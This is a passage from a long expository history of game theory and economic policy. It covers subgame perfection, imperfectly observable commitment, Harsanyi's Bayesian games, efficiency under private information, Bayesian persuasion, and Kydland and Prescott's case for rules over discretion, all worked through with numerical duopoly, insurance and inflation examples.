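The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the incumbent's decision after entry. In the second, the incumbent is the only player, so equilibrium means taking its better option, which is to share. The plan to fight is therefore not an equilibrium of that subgame. Since the incumbent will share, the entrant gets 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters. This procedure, called backward induction, solves the last decisions first, replaces each with the payoffs it leads to, and then moves to the decisions before them. In a finite game where the players move one at a time and see every earlier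 move, it finds the subgame perfect equilibria.

In the duopoly with a leader, backward induction gives outputs of 5 and 2.5. It also rules out firm 1's threat to flood the market, unless firm 1 can commit to it.

Subgame perfection does not rule out every incredible threat. Suppose the entrant can open either a large shop or a small one, and the incumbent must respond without knowing which. The payoffs are the same as before for both sizes. The incumbent's information set now contains two points, so no subgame starts there. The equilibrium in which the incumbent threatens to fight is therefore still subgame perfect, even though sharing is better for it in both cases. Selten's trembling-hand equilibrium of 1975 rules out this threat by allowing for a small chance of mistakes at every move.

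### Commitment as a move in the game

Selten pointed out that the normal form cannot show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect. The entry game would have the same payoff table if the incumbent had to commit to its response at the same moment as the entrant chose. The incumbent could not reconsider later, so both equilibria would be subgame perfect. The predicted outcome therefore depends on when the incumbent can commit and on what the entrant sees.

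| When the incumbent settles its response | Equilibrium outcome | Payoff of incumbent | Payoff of entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| After entry | Entry, then sharing | 2 | 2 |
| At the same time as the entrant's choice, irrevocably | Either entry and sharing, or no entry | 2 or 5 | 2 or 1 |
| Before the entrant's choice, visibly and irrevocably | No entry | 5 | 1 |

Before Selten, a theorist could defend the incumbent's plan to fight entry, which was best in advance, by pointing out that it was part of an equilibrium. Under subgame perfection, the threat is credible only if the incumbent has an earlier move that makes fighting its best response. Committing to forfeit more than 2 if it ever shares the market would be enough. The incumbent would give up as much as 3 to make this commitment, the difference between its payoff of 5 without entry and 2 from sharing.

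*Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* (van Damme, 1991) describes noncooperative game theory as the study of players who cannot sign binding agreements. A theorist who believes that some player can bind herself therefore has to write that ability into the rules of the game. Economists came to do this by building games in stages. In his Nobel lecture, Selten mentions a 1983 model by David Kreps and José Scheinkman in which two firms first build production capacity and then compete on price. The capacity is a commitment in Schelling's sense because the firms cannot undo it in the second stage.

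Subgame perfection assumes that the entrant is sure the incumbent will act in its own interest after entry. This is easy to accept when the incumbent has one decision left and will never meet another entrant, but harder when further entrants are watching. Selten himself raised this problem in 1978 with a repeated version of the game.

### When the follower cannot see clearly

Schelling had insisted that a commitment must be visible. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in the follower's observation of the commitment removes the leader's advantage.

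The duopoly shows why. To keep the calculation short, suppose firm 1 can produce only 5 or 3.33, and firm 2 can produce only 2.5 or 3.33. Each pair lists firm 1's profit first.

| | Firm 2 produces 2.5 | Firm 2 produces 3.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 produces 5 | 12.5, 6.25 | 8.3, 5.6 |
| Firm 1 produces 3.33 | 13.9, 10.4 | 11.1, 11.1 |

Before choosing its output, firm 2 receives a report of firm 1's output that is wrong 1 time in 100. The only equilibrium without randomization has both firms producing 3.33, as if firm 2 had seen nothing. Firm 1 cannot always produce 5 in equilibrium, because firm 2 would expect 5, attribute any report of 3.33 to error, and produce 2.5 regardless. Firm 1 could then switch to 3.33 and earn 13.9 instead of 12.5. This argument fails if reports are perfectly accurate, because firm 2 would know from a report of 3.33 that firm 1 had departed from its plan.

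Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on leaving out mixed strategies. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the duopoly, firm 1 produces 5 with probability 99 percent and 3.33 with probability 1 percent. A report of 3.33 is then as likely to be true as false, which leaves firm 2 indifferent between producing 2.5 and 3.33. It produces 3.33 about 51 percent of the time after that report, and always produces 2.5 after a report of 5. Firm 1 earns about 12.48 on average whichever output it chooses, so it has no reason to change its probabilities, and it earns almost as much as it would without noise.

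Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had proved a related result for games with any number of leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs are specially chosen, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

The equilibrium without a leader's advantage also survives, so the dispute becomes about which equilibrium people would reach. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage*, applied many learning and evolutionary processes to Bagwell's example and found that almost all of them allow the outcome without the advantage. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment that suggests the opposite. It used four versions of a similar game that differed in the quality of the follower's signal, and experienced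 players did not behave as Bagwell's result predicts. The experiment is better evidence about what people do, though it covers only one small game.

A similar difficulty arises if the follower has to pay to observe the leader's output. If firm 2 can predict firm 1's output, it has no reason to spend even a small sum on checking it, and firm 1 then has no reason to produce 5. Checking would be worthwhile if firm 1 randomized. But if firm 1 can choose any output and firm 2 sees it either exactly or not at all, firm 1's average profit has a single peak whatever the chance that firm 2 looks, so firm 1 will not randomize. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that a small cost of observation removes the value of commitment in many standard games, including the usual leader–follower duopoly, but that the value returns if players are not fully rational. The form of observation also matters. Pelosse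 (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment in full in a contest where the second mover can buy a more or less precise signal.

### Committing to a random choice

Firm 1 may want to randomize even when it can fully commit. In the two-output duopoly, suppose it commits to producing 5 with a probability just above one half and 3.33 otherwise, and firm 2 sees the probabilities but not the outcome. Firm 2's best reply is still 2.5. Firm 1 then earns about 13.2 on average, roughly midway between 12.5 and 13.9, which is more than it could earn by committing to either output alone.

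In some games a leader must randomize to avoid a loss. Suppose two people each show heads or tails, and one wins when the coins match while the other wins when they differ. A player who visibly commits to heads is sure to lose, but if she commits to a fair toss, she does as well on average as she would if both chose at once. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that in two-player games where the leader can commit to a mixed strategy, the set of her equilibrium payoffs is at least as high as the set when both players choose at once. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

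*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) builds on their work and shows when the leader needs to randomize. Except in games with a certain kind of tie, if the leader's best commitment involves no randomness, it and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which both choose at the same time. A leader who can do better than every such equilibrium must therefore commit to a mixture. The duopoly shows why. When firm 1 is committed to 5 and firm 2 replies with 2.5, firm 1 would rather produce 3.33, and it can commit to doing so with some probability without changing firm 2's reply.

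Schelling's condition of visibility is harder to meet for a mixture than for a single action. Firm 2 has to know the odds, and it can infer very little about them from one observed output. Firm 1 would have to leave the draw to a device that firm 2 can inspect and firm 1 cannot override, because firm 1 would always prefer a draw of 3.33.

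## 1967–2011: Judging a strategy before and after private information arrives

The two firms in the duopoly could predict each other's output because both knew that a unit costs 4 to make. Real competitors often don't know each other's costs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, John Harsanyi (1967) considered it a major deficiency that game theory dealt almost entirely with games whose rules every player knows. He used the term "games of incomplete information" for those in which some players don't fully know the rules. They differ from games of imperfect information, such as poker, in which the players know the rules but may not have seen every earlier move.

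Suppose firm 1 is unsure of firm 2's costs. Its best output depends on what it believes those costs are. Firm 2's output depends on what it thinks firm 1 believes, so firm 1 needs a belief about that as well, and so on without end. If beliefs are probabilities, each level is a probability distribution over the distributions at the level below. Harsanyi accepted that mathematicians could define such a sequence properly, but he thought any model built on it would be extremely cumbersome.

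### Types and a chance move

Harsanyi first reduced every kind of ignorance about the rules to ignorance about payoffs. For example, if firm 1 does not know whether its rival can build a second plant, the theorist can assume that the rival can, but that firm 1 does not know whether doing so would be ruinous for the rival. He then gathered each player's private information into a single object, the player's type, which covers the player's own payoffs and beliefs about the others. He also added a chance move at the start of the game that draws everyone's type from a probability distribution known to all, after which each player sees only their own type.

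The new game has complete but imperfect information, so a theorist can look for its Nash equilibria. Harsanyi treated it as equivalent to the original game if each type's beliefs about the other players match those obtained by updating the prior on that type with Bayes' rule. The players still have beliefs about one another's beliefs, but a theorist can calculate them from the prior.

In a variant of the duopoly, the price is still 14 minus total output and firm 1's unit cost is still 4, but firm 2's unit cost is either 2 or 6 with equal probability, and only firm 2 knows which. If firm 1 produces q₁, firm 2's best reply is (12 − q₁)/2 when its cost is low and (8 − q₁)/2 when its cost is high, which averages (10 − q₁)/2. Firm 1's best reply depends only on this average, so firm 1 produces 10/3, as it did when it knew that firm 2's cost was 4.

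| Firm 2's unit cost | Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 18.8 |
| 6 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 5.4 |

*Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes from Ohio State University, points out that a player of one type has to consider what he would have done as another type, because the other players respond to his whole plan. If firm 1 knew that firm 2's cost was 6, it would produce 4 and firm 2 would produce 2. Because firm 1 doesn't know whether the cost is 6 or 2, it produces less than 4, so firm 2 produces 2.33 when its cost is 6.

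### One planner or several players

In Harsanyi's main version, firm 2 is a single player whose strategy specifies an output for each of its two possible costs. It can judge this strategy ex ante, before chance sets its cost. Harsanyi called this unrealistic, since it seems to imply that a player exists for some time without knowing their own type. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, calls the ex ante stage a metaphor. Whether it can be more than a metaphor was disputed in the 1990s.

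Harsanyi credited Selten with a version that omits this stage. It has a separate player for every type, so the duopoly has three players: firm 1, a low-cost firm 2 and a high-cost firm 2. All three choose an output, then a lottery decides which firm 2 will compete, and the other gets nothing. Each player can know its own cost from the beginning, so all of its judgements are interim. The high-cost firm 2 has an even chance of competing, which halves its expected profit from every output but does not change which output is best.

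Selten's version is also artificial, because some of its players are fictitious, but it works even when the players' beliefs do not all come from one prior.

### Why the two versions give the same strategies

Fix the strategies of all the other players. Write p(t) for the prior probability that a player has type t, s(t) for the action that strategy s prescribes for that type, and V(t, a) for the interim expected payoff of type t from action a. Her ex ante expected payoff is then

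U(s) = Σ p(t) × V(t, s(t))

The fruit grower's payoff was a sum of the same kind, with forecasts in place of types. The action s(t) appears only in the term for type t, so changing it does not affect the payoffs of the player's other types.

As with the grower, U is at its maximum exactly when every term with a positive weight is at its maximum. So a strategy maximises the ex ante payoff exactly when it maximises the interim payoff of every type that can occur.

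Firm 2's ex ante profit is ½(18.8) + ½(5.4) = 12.1. If it planned to produce 3.33 when its cost is high, it would earn 4.4 instead of 5.4 in that case, and its ex ante profit would fall by half the difference, to 11.6.

The argument applies to each player in turn, so the two versions also have the same equilibria. Harsanyi (1968), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II*, proved that every Nash equilibrium of the game with the chance move gives an equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. Theorists can therefore use whichever version makes the calculation easier. Ohio State University's notes recommend the planning version for games with a continuum of types.

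Like the grower's result, this one relies on expected utility and does not cover cases with probability zero. Games with uncountably many types need more care, because each type may have probability zero and the sum becomes an integral. Simon (2001), in *Games Of Incomplete Information, Ergodic Theory, And The Measurability Of Bayesian Equilibria*, showed that if a certain mathematical conjecture holds, some game with a common prior has an equilibrium under one of the two definitions but not the other.

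### Agreements made before and after the news

The equivalence applies to one player's choice when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. An agreement changes what several people do at once, so people may want different agreements before and after they learn their types. Harsanyi noticed this in his second paper, where he worked through a game in which two players can cooperate. He found that the normal form represented the game badly because it treats players as if they could commit themselves before learning their types, whereas the players he had in mind can commit only afterwards.

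Suppose one of two people will receive 100 and the other nothing, with equal chances, and each values an amount of money at its square root. They can agree in advance to split the money equally.

| | Value before the draw | Value to the lucky person afterwards | Value to the unlucky person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what they receive | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| They split the money | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

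Before the draw, both want the agreement. Each values the gamble the same as a certain 25, so each would give up as much as half of the 50 they get from sharing to have the agreement. After the draw, the lucky person would get a utility of 10 by keeping the money and 7.07 by sharing it, so he refuses. He is in a similar position to the person in counterfactual mugging whom the predictor asks for money after the coin has landed. To share, they need to sign a contract before the draw that a court will enforce after it.

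The lucky person's refusal does not contradict the equivalence. Without a contract, keeping the money is his best action at either date, because sharing when he wins would not make the other person share when she wins. Sharing benefits them ex ante only because the contract binds them both.

A partial leak of the result would make the agreement harder to reach but not impossible. If both people hear a forecast of the winner that is right 70 percent of the time, the favourite's expected utility from keeping whatever he wins is 7, slightly less than from an equal split, so he still accepts one. If the forecast is right 75 percent of the time, his expected utility rises to 7.5 and he turns down an equal split. He would still accept a guaranteed 57, and the other person would gladly take the remaining 43. When the forecast is certain, no agreement is possible. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed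 out in 1971 that early information can leave everyone worse off in this way.

### Three standards of efficiency

Economists call an arrangement efficient if no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. When people have private information, whether an arrangement is efficient depends on when one measures how well off they are. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) compares efficiency standards for different dates and applies them to decision rules, which specify what will happen for every combination of types.

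- A rule is ex ante efficient if no other rule raises one person's expected utility, as judged before anyone knows their type, without lowering another person's.
- It is interim efficient if no other rule raises the expected utility of one type without lowering that of some other type. Two types of the same person count separately.
- It is ex post efficient if no other rule makes someone better off in one state of the world without making someone worse off in that state or another.

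If all types have positive probability, every ex ante efficient rule is interim efficient, and every interim efficient rule is ex post efficient. Suppose a change of rule helps someone in some state and hurts nobody in any state. A type's expected utility is an average over states, so the change also helps some type and hurts none. A person's ex ante utility is an average over their types, so any change that helps some type and hurts none also helps some person ex ante and hurts nobody. A rule that is not ex post efficient is therefore not interim efficient, and a rule that is not interim efficient is not ex ante efficient.

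The reverse does not hold. In the insurance example, the rule that each person keeps what they receive is interim efficient if both learn the result before they can sign, because any sharing hurts the lucky type. But it is not ex ante efficient, because an equal split is better for both in advance. If they have learned nothing by the interim stage, the rule is not interim efficient either, though it is still ex post efficient. An equal split is efficient at all three stages.

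The example assumes that both people, and a court, can see who received the money. If each person's luck were independent and private, a lucky person could claim to have received nothing and collect from the other. Holmstrom and Myerson therefore applied each standard twice, once to all rules and once only to rules that give people an incentive to report their types honestly, which produced six concepts. According to *Robust Efficiency* (2017), they regarded the ex post stage as one at which all information has become public, so nobody has anything left to misreport. Hahn and Yannelis, in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, distinguish notions of efficiency partly by whether people redistribute goods using their own private information, common knowledge, or their pooled information.

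### A good rule that everyone votes to abandon

Holmstrom and Myerson showed that people may unanimously reject a rule that is efficient among the rules that induce honesty. In an example of this, two business partners, Ann and Bob, must choose where to build a warehouse. Ann's customers are either in the north or in the south. Bob always prefers the north, and the south would be either merely unprofitable or ruinous for him. Each partner knows only their own situation, and all four combinations are equally likely.

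| | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, northern customers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ann, southern customers | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Bob, south unprofitable | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob, south ruinous | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Under their rule, the partners build in the middle if Bob reports that the south would ruin him, and otherwise where Ann's customers are. Bob is willing to report honestly. If the south would be merely unprofitable, the truth gives him an equal chance of 2 and 0, which averages to the 1 he would get for certain by lying. If the south would ruin him, he strictly prefers the truth. Ann also does best to be honest. Among rules that induce honesty, no other is better for one type without being worse for another, and none gives the partners a higher average total than this one's 5.

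But suppose Ann learns that her customers are in the north and proposes dropping the rule and building there. She expects 1.5 under the rule and would get 2 from the north. Bob expects 1 under the rule, whichever type he is, and would also get 2, so both vote for the change. If Bob knows that Ann always makes this proposal when her customers are in the north, he will infer from her silence that they are in the south. He will then claim that the south would ruin him, whether or not it is true, and they will build in the middle. Ann will get 4 instead of the average of 6.5 she would have got under the rule. Her average over both cases falls from 4 to 3, so before learning where her customers are, she would have preferred to commit to not making the proposal.

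Holmstrom and Myerson called a rule durable if it can resist such unanimous rejection, and proved that efficient and durable rules exist. They also proved that a rule that induces honesty is efficient if no other such rule improves on it on any event that is common knowledge. Ann and Bob's vote does not count against their rule by this test, because Bob does not know in advance where Ann's customers are. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends the result to types that need not come from a prior, so efficiency can be judged this way without an ex ante stage.

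How much this matters in practice depends on when people can make binding agreements. Crawford (1985) studied this timing in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*. He referred to arguments that people can contract efficiently if they agree on a procedure before they observe their private information. These arguments are in the spirit of the Coase theorem, which claims that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. Ann and Bob could contract efficiently in this way only if they could also bind themselves not to vote again.

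### Committing to what others will learn

In the duopoly with unknown costs, firm 2 could have an auditor publish its cost every year. It would then earn 21.8 when its cost is 2 and 4 when its cost is 6, for an average of 12.9. If it keeps its cost secret, it averages 12.1, so before learning its cost it would choose publication. But in a year when its cost is 6, it would rather keep the cost secret and earn 5.4. It would do better still if firm 1 believed its cost was 2, because firm 1 would then produce less. Firm 1 therefore has no reason to trust an unaudited announcement.

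*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studied how someone would design such an information policy if he could commit to it in advance. In the main example, a prosecutor wants to convict every defendant, while a judge wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30 defendants in 100 are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she acquits everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict those 30.

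The prosecutor can do better with a less accurate investigation. Suppose it reports "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, chosen at random, and "innocent" for the other 40. The judge knows the investigation works this way. A report of "guilty" then means an even chance of guilt, so she convicts, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions. He could not get more, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, and only 30 are.

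The judge has gained nothing from the investigation, although she has not made a mistake. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, as she would have by acquitting everyone.

Kamenica and Gentzkow based a general method on the fact that the judge's beliefs after the report must average to her prior. In the example, she is certain of innocence 40 percent of the time and thinks guilt and innocence equally likely the other 60 percent, so her average belief in guilt is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Any set of beliefs with the right average can result from some investigation, so the prosecutor needs to find the set that yields the most convictions. For any prior below one half, the highest possible conviction rate is twice the share of guilty defendants.

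This policy is best for the prosecutor ex ante, but he would want to break it after seeing some of the results. In the 40 cases where the report should be "innocent", he would rather say "guilty". If he were free to do so, the judge would expect it and ignore his reports, and the prosecutor would get no convictions.

The prosecutor needs only a limited commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed that he would never want to investigate further after seeing the result, because more evidence could not help him after "innocent" and could only weaken his case after "guilty". They also showed that he can be free to conceal results, provided that he cannot fake them and the judge knows which investigation he chose, because she will then take silence as a sign of innocence. Similarly, if firm 2 could prove its cost, it would not need to commit to publishing it. It would reveal the cost whenever it was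 2, and firm 1 would infer from silence that it was 6.

In many settings, laws or institutions provide the commitment. American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Major medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol any patients, which makes its design visible, as Schelling thought a commitment had to be. A school that knows exactly how good its students are can adopt a coarse grading policy. Where a sender cannot commit, Kamenica and Gentzkow's solution still gives an upper limit on what the sender can gain from any form of communication.

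*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers cases between full commitment and none. In one example, a central bank issues reports to influence how much a firm invests, and a weaker bank persuades less because the firm no longer fully trusts its reports. The prosecutor can lose influence in the same way. Suppose he secretly writes 1 report in 10 himself, and always writes "guilty". Under the original policy, 34 innocent defendants in 100 would be reported guilty along with the 30 guilty ones, so the judge would acquit everyone. He can restore the 60 convictions by making the investigation more accurate, so that it wrongly reports "guilty" for only 23 of the 63 innocent defendants whose reports he does not write. But if he writes more than 3 reports in 7, even a perfectly accurate investigation in the remaining cases will not persuade the judge to convict anyone.

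## 1977–1983: Rules against discretion in economic policy

The prosecutor has to commit because he and the judge want different things. Until 1977, economists saw no need for commitment by a government that wanted exactly what its citizens wanted. They had argued since the 1930s about whether central banks should follow fixed rules, but the case for rules rested on the failings of policymakers. Milton Friedman, for example, argued that monetary policy takes effect after long and unpredictable delays, and that public opinion and political pressure sway central bankers. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, recalls that there seemed to be no reason to bind an intelligent and well-meaning policymaker to a rule. Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, gives the reasoning behind this view. A policymaker with discretion can do whatever a good rule prescribes, and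 can also do something else when circumstances change.

Discretion here means choosing the best action at each date while taking other people's existing expectations as given. Many economists wanted governments to plan this way using optimal control theory, a branch of mathematics for steering systems that change over time. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out to show that the method would still work if people had rational expectations, meaning forecasts that are right on average. They noticed that it did not produce the best available policies, but at first they thought this was a minor problem. After criticism from another economist, Christopher Sims, they reached a much more radical conclusion in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977). They argued that a government can know exactly how the economy works, share its citizens' goals, choose the best action at every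 date, and still do worse than if it had followed a rule.

### The term that discretion leaves out

Their argument needs only two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and private citizens make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on an objective S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂), which the government wants to make as large as possible. Citizens respond to policy as follows:

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂) and x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

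The later policy π₂ appears in X₁ because people look ahead when they make their first decision.

In the second period, x₁ is already in the past. A government with discretion therefore adjusts π₂ until a small further change would have no net effect on S, either directly or through x₂:

∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂π₂ = 0

A government that chooses π₂ at the outset, and can bind itself to it, has to satisfy a longer condition:

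∂S/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ × [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The additional term is the effect of the expected later policy on the earlier private choice, multiplied by the social value of a change in that choice. The condition for discretion omits this term, so the two conditions agree only if it is zero. This happens when expectations about π₂ do not affect x₁, or when a small change in x₁ does not affect S.

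In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) says that a conflict requires that expectations about later policy influence what people do now, and that what each person does now affect others.

The government in this argument considers the entire future at each date, so it isn't short-sighted. Kydland and Prescott wrote that it is "hard to fault a policymaker acting consistently". The problem arises because nothing induces a later government to consider how people's expectations of its policy shaped decisions they have already made.

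### Flood plains, patents and tax credits

One of their examples is a flood plain on which it would be better if nobody lived. To put numbers on it, suppose that living there is worth 1 to each of 100 families, that levees would cost taxpayers 150, and that floods would otherwise do damage of 4 to each house. If the families build and the government protects them, society loses 50 overall. If they build and it doesn't, society loses 300. Once the houses are there, a government that cares about social welfare will build the levees, and families who foresee this will build the houses. A law against building on the plain would avoid the loss of 50, as would a refusal to build levees that the families believed. (One house would not justify levees, so each family has to expect others to build too.)

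Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains by letting everybody use it freely. As Barro describes it, a policymaker with pure discretion would cancel all the old patents, "once and for all", and go on issuing new ones. Inventors would realise that the new patents would soon be old enough to cancel too. Few economists would have recommended this policy, and those who studied patents asked instead how long a patent should last. Kydland and Prescott thought that standard advice on managing the economy was equally absurd, but that economists had failed to notice.

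They supported this claim with simulations of an investment tax credit, which a government raises or lowers to steady the economy. A firm's response to today's credit depends on the credit it expects later. In the simulations, economists estimate how firms invest under the existing policy. The government then chooses the best policy on the assumption that firms will keep behaving the same way. But the new policy changes how firms invest, so the economists make new estimates, the government chooses another policy, and the process repeats.

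This process usually settled on a policy, and whenever it did, Kydland and Prescott found a simple rule that did better, typically by a substantial amount. In one simulation, the first two rounds improved the economy's performance, but later rounds worsened it, and the final policy was decidedly worse than keeping the credit constant. The loss was about the same as if the target variables had been off by an average of 10 percent. In another simulation, the process never settled, and every round made the economy's fluctuations larger. These results depend on invented weights for the government's goals and a very simple model of investment, so they show that the usual method could do harm, but not how often it did.

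Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, because the public can easily see when a government breaks them. They also suggested that Congress could legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that would take effect only after two years. People would then have time to adapt to any change, so the government could not exploit decisions they had already made. However, a legislature can change its own laws. Barro points out that in 1933 the Gold Standard Act gave inadequate protection to Americans who held gold or had contracts denominated in it.

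### The inflation model

The best-known application is inflation. Firms and workers often agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire more people and produce more. If everyone foresaw the inflation, wages already allow for it and output stays at its normal level.

Kydland and Prescott analysed this case with a diagram. Robert Barro and David Gordon turned it into a full theory of monetary policy in 1983, and Fischer gives a one-period version. Write π for inflation, πᵉ for the inflation people expect, and y for the output gap, the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. In suitable units, the gap is

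y = π − πᵉ

and the central bank wants to minimise the loss

L = π² + λ(y − k)²

The weight λ measures how much the bank cares about output compared with inflation, and k is the output gap it would like. The model requires k to be positive, meaning that the bank would like output to be above normal. The usual justification is that taxes and benefits discourage work, which makes normal output lower than citizens would want.

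With discretion, the bank chooses π after people have formed their expectations. Setting the derivative of L with respect to π to zero gives 2π + 2λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0, or

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ)

People understand this, so they expect the inflation the bank will choose. Substituting πᵉ = π gives π = λk. Because nobody is surprised, output is at its normal level, and the loss is λk²(1 + λ).

If the bank can instead make a binding promise, people will expect the inflation it promises. The output gap will be zero whatever the promise, so the best promise is zero inflation, and the loss is λk². But if people believe this promise and the bank is free to break it, the bank will choose inflation of λk/(1 + λ), and the loss will be only λk²/(1 + λ).

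The table below shows the results for λ = 1 and k = 2. In the last row, the bank suddenly stops inflation that everyone expects.

| Case | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Promise of zero inflation, kept | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Promise of zero inflation, believed and broken | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sudden stop | 2 | 0 | −2 | 16 |

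The loss of 2 is the lowest in the table, but it cannot be an equilibrium outcome, because people would have to expect zero inflation from a bank that they know would then choose 1. If they expected 1, the bank would choose 1.5, and if they expected 1.5, it would choose 1.75. The bank chooses what people expect only when they expect 2. At that point, a little surprise inflation would still raise output, but its harm would cancel the benefit.

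The bank therefore has a loss of 8, whereas its loss would be 4 if it could bind itself in advance. At the discretionary outcome, raising inflation slightly adds 2π to the loss through inflation and subtracts 2λk through output, and these amounts are equal. This calculation omits the effect on expectations, which a bank choosing in advance would also count. Including it adds 2λk back and leaves only the 2π from inflation.

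In duopoly terms, the bank earns its Stackelberg payoff when it can commit before people form their expectations, but under discretion it moves second. Some writers on decision theory read the model as a Newcomb problem in which the public's forecast is the prediction.

The public can't solve the problem by forming its expectations strategically. If everyone expected inflation of −2, the bank would choose zero inflation, output would be 2 above normal, and the loss would be zero. Fischer explains that this isn't an equilibrium either, because people would be expecting something they knew would not happen. Each member of the public loses individually by agreeing to a wage based on a wrong forecast.

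Barro calls the kept promise second best and discretion third best. The first best would require removing whatever keeps normal output too low. The bank's attempt to get closer to the first best through surprise inflation pushes the economy from second best to third. If k were zero, discretion would produce zero inflation and nobody would need a rule. Later economists looked for substitutes for a binding promise, including the bank's fear of losing the public's trust and the appointment of central bankers who dislike inflation more than the public does.

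### Taxes on capital and on money

The problem can also arise without a link between inflation and output. In 1980, Fischer analysed a case, originally from Prescott, in which a government taxes capital. Before people invest, the government wants to promise a moderate tax to avoid discouraging them. Once they have invested, they cannot undo it, so a heavier tax on existing capital would not reduce that investment.

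Suppose each household has 100, which it can spend now or invest to receive 150 next year. Next year the government will need 60 from each household. It can tax wages, but every 4 it collects that way costs households another 1, because the tax discourages work. It promises to take 40 from each household's investment and 20 from its wages.

| What the government does | What households do | What each household has, apart from its untaxed wages |
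|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise | Invest | 85 |
| Takes all 60 from investments, unexpectedly | Invest | 90 |
| Would take all 60 from investments, as everyone expects | Spend the 100 now | 25 |

A household that expected to pay 60 on its investment would be left with 90, so it would rather spend the 100. The government would then have to raise all its revenue from wages, at an additional cost of 15.

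Breaking the promise by surprise would make every household better off by 5, so the government would not be benefiting at anyone's expense. Kydland and Prescott (1980), in *A Competitive Theory of Fluctuations*, stress that the inconsistency arises even if the government's only aim is the welfare of a representative citizen. But Stokey cautions that the apparent agreement of interests is partly illusory, because the households have similar payoffs rather than a shared one. A household facing the heavier tax would most prefer that the others invest and pay the tax while it spends its own 100. If the households were a team with a single payoff, they would all invest even when they expected that tax.

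Guillermo Calvo found a similar conflict in 1978 in a model of money. People hold money because it is convenient for making payments, and inflation taxes it by eroding its value. If they expect high inflation they hold less, so a government wants to promise low inflation. Once they have decided how much to hold, the government can raise revenue by printing more money than they expected, without changing those decisions. Barro extended this reasoning to government bonds that promise a fixed sum of money. It implies that inflation will be higher when the government has more such debt, and lower when the debt is indexed to prices.

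These cases also require an existing distortion. If taxing wages caused no economic loss beyond the revenue collected, the government could leave investments untaxed and would have no reason to break its promise.

### A fixed objective and a constraint that lapses

Strotz's planner later abandons her plans because her tastes change. Kydland and Prescott contrasted their result with Robert Pollak's work in that tradition, in which successive generations have different preferences. The government in Kydland and Prescott's model has the same objective throughout. In the tax example, it ranks the three outcomes in the same order before and after households invest: 90 is better than 85, which is better than 25.

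The outcomes the government can reach change once households have invested. At the planning stage, households will invest only if they expect a moderate tax. The government cannot plan for the 90, because households would foresee the heavier tax and spend their money. After they have invested, their expectations no longer constrain the government, and it can reach the 90.

This affects how the later decision-maker views the commitment. When the day comes, the woman who planned to do the large task no longer thinks it is worth doing. The government would also like to be released from its promise once households have invested, but it can still agree that it was right to bind itself, since otherwise there would be no investments to tax.

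### Did central bankers aim too high?

Inflation in the United States rose from the 1960s until the early 1980s and then fell, and the Barro–Gordon model offers an explanation. But the model assumes that k is greater than zero. Alan Blinder, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, made a well-known objection to this assumption in *What Central Bankers Could Learn from Academics* (1997), drawing on his experience at the bank. As Chappell and McGregor (2003) summarise his argument in *Did Time Inconsistency Contribute to the Great Inflation?*, officials who understand that they cannot keep unemployment below its natural rate (the rate that goes with normal output) will not try to. The economist Bradford DeLong similarly found no sign that time inconsistency had played a part in the Federal Reserve's deliberations in the 1970s.

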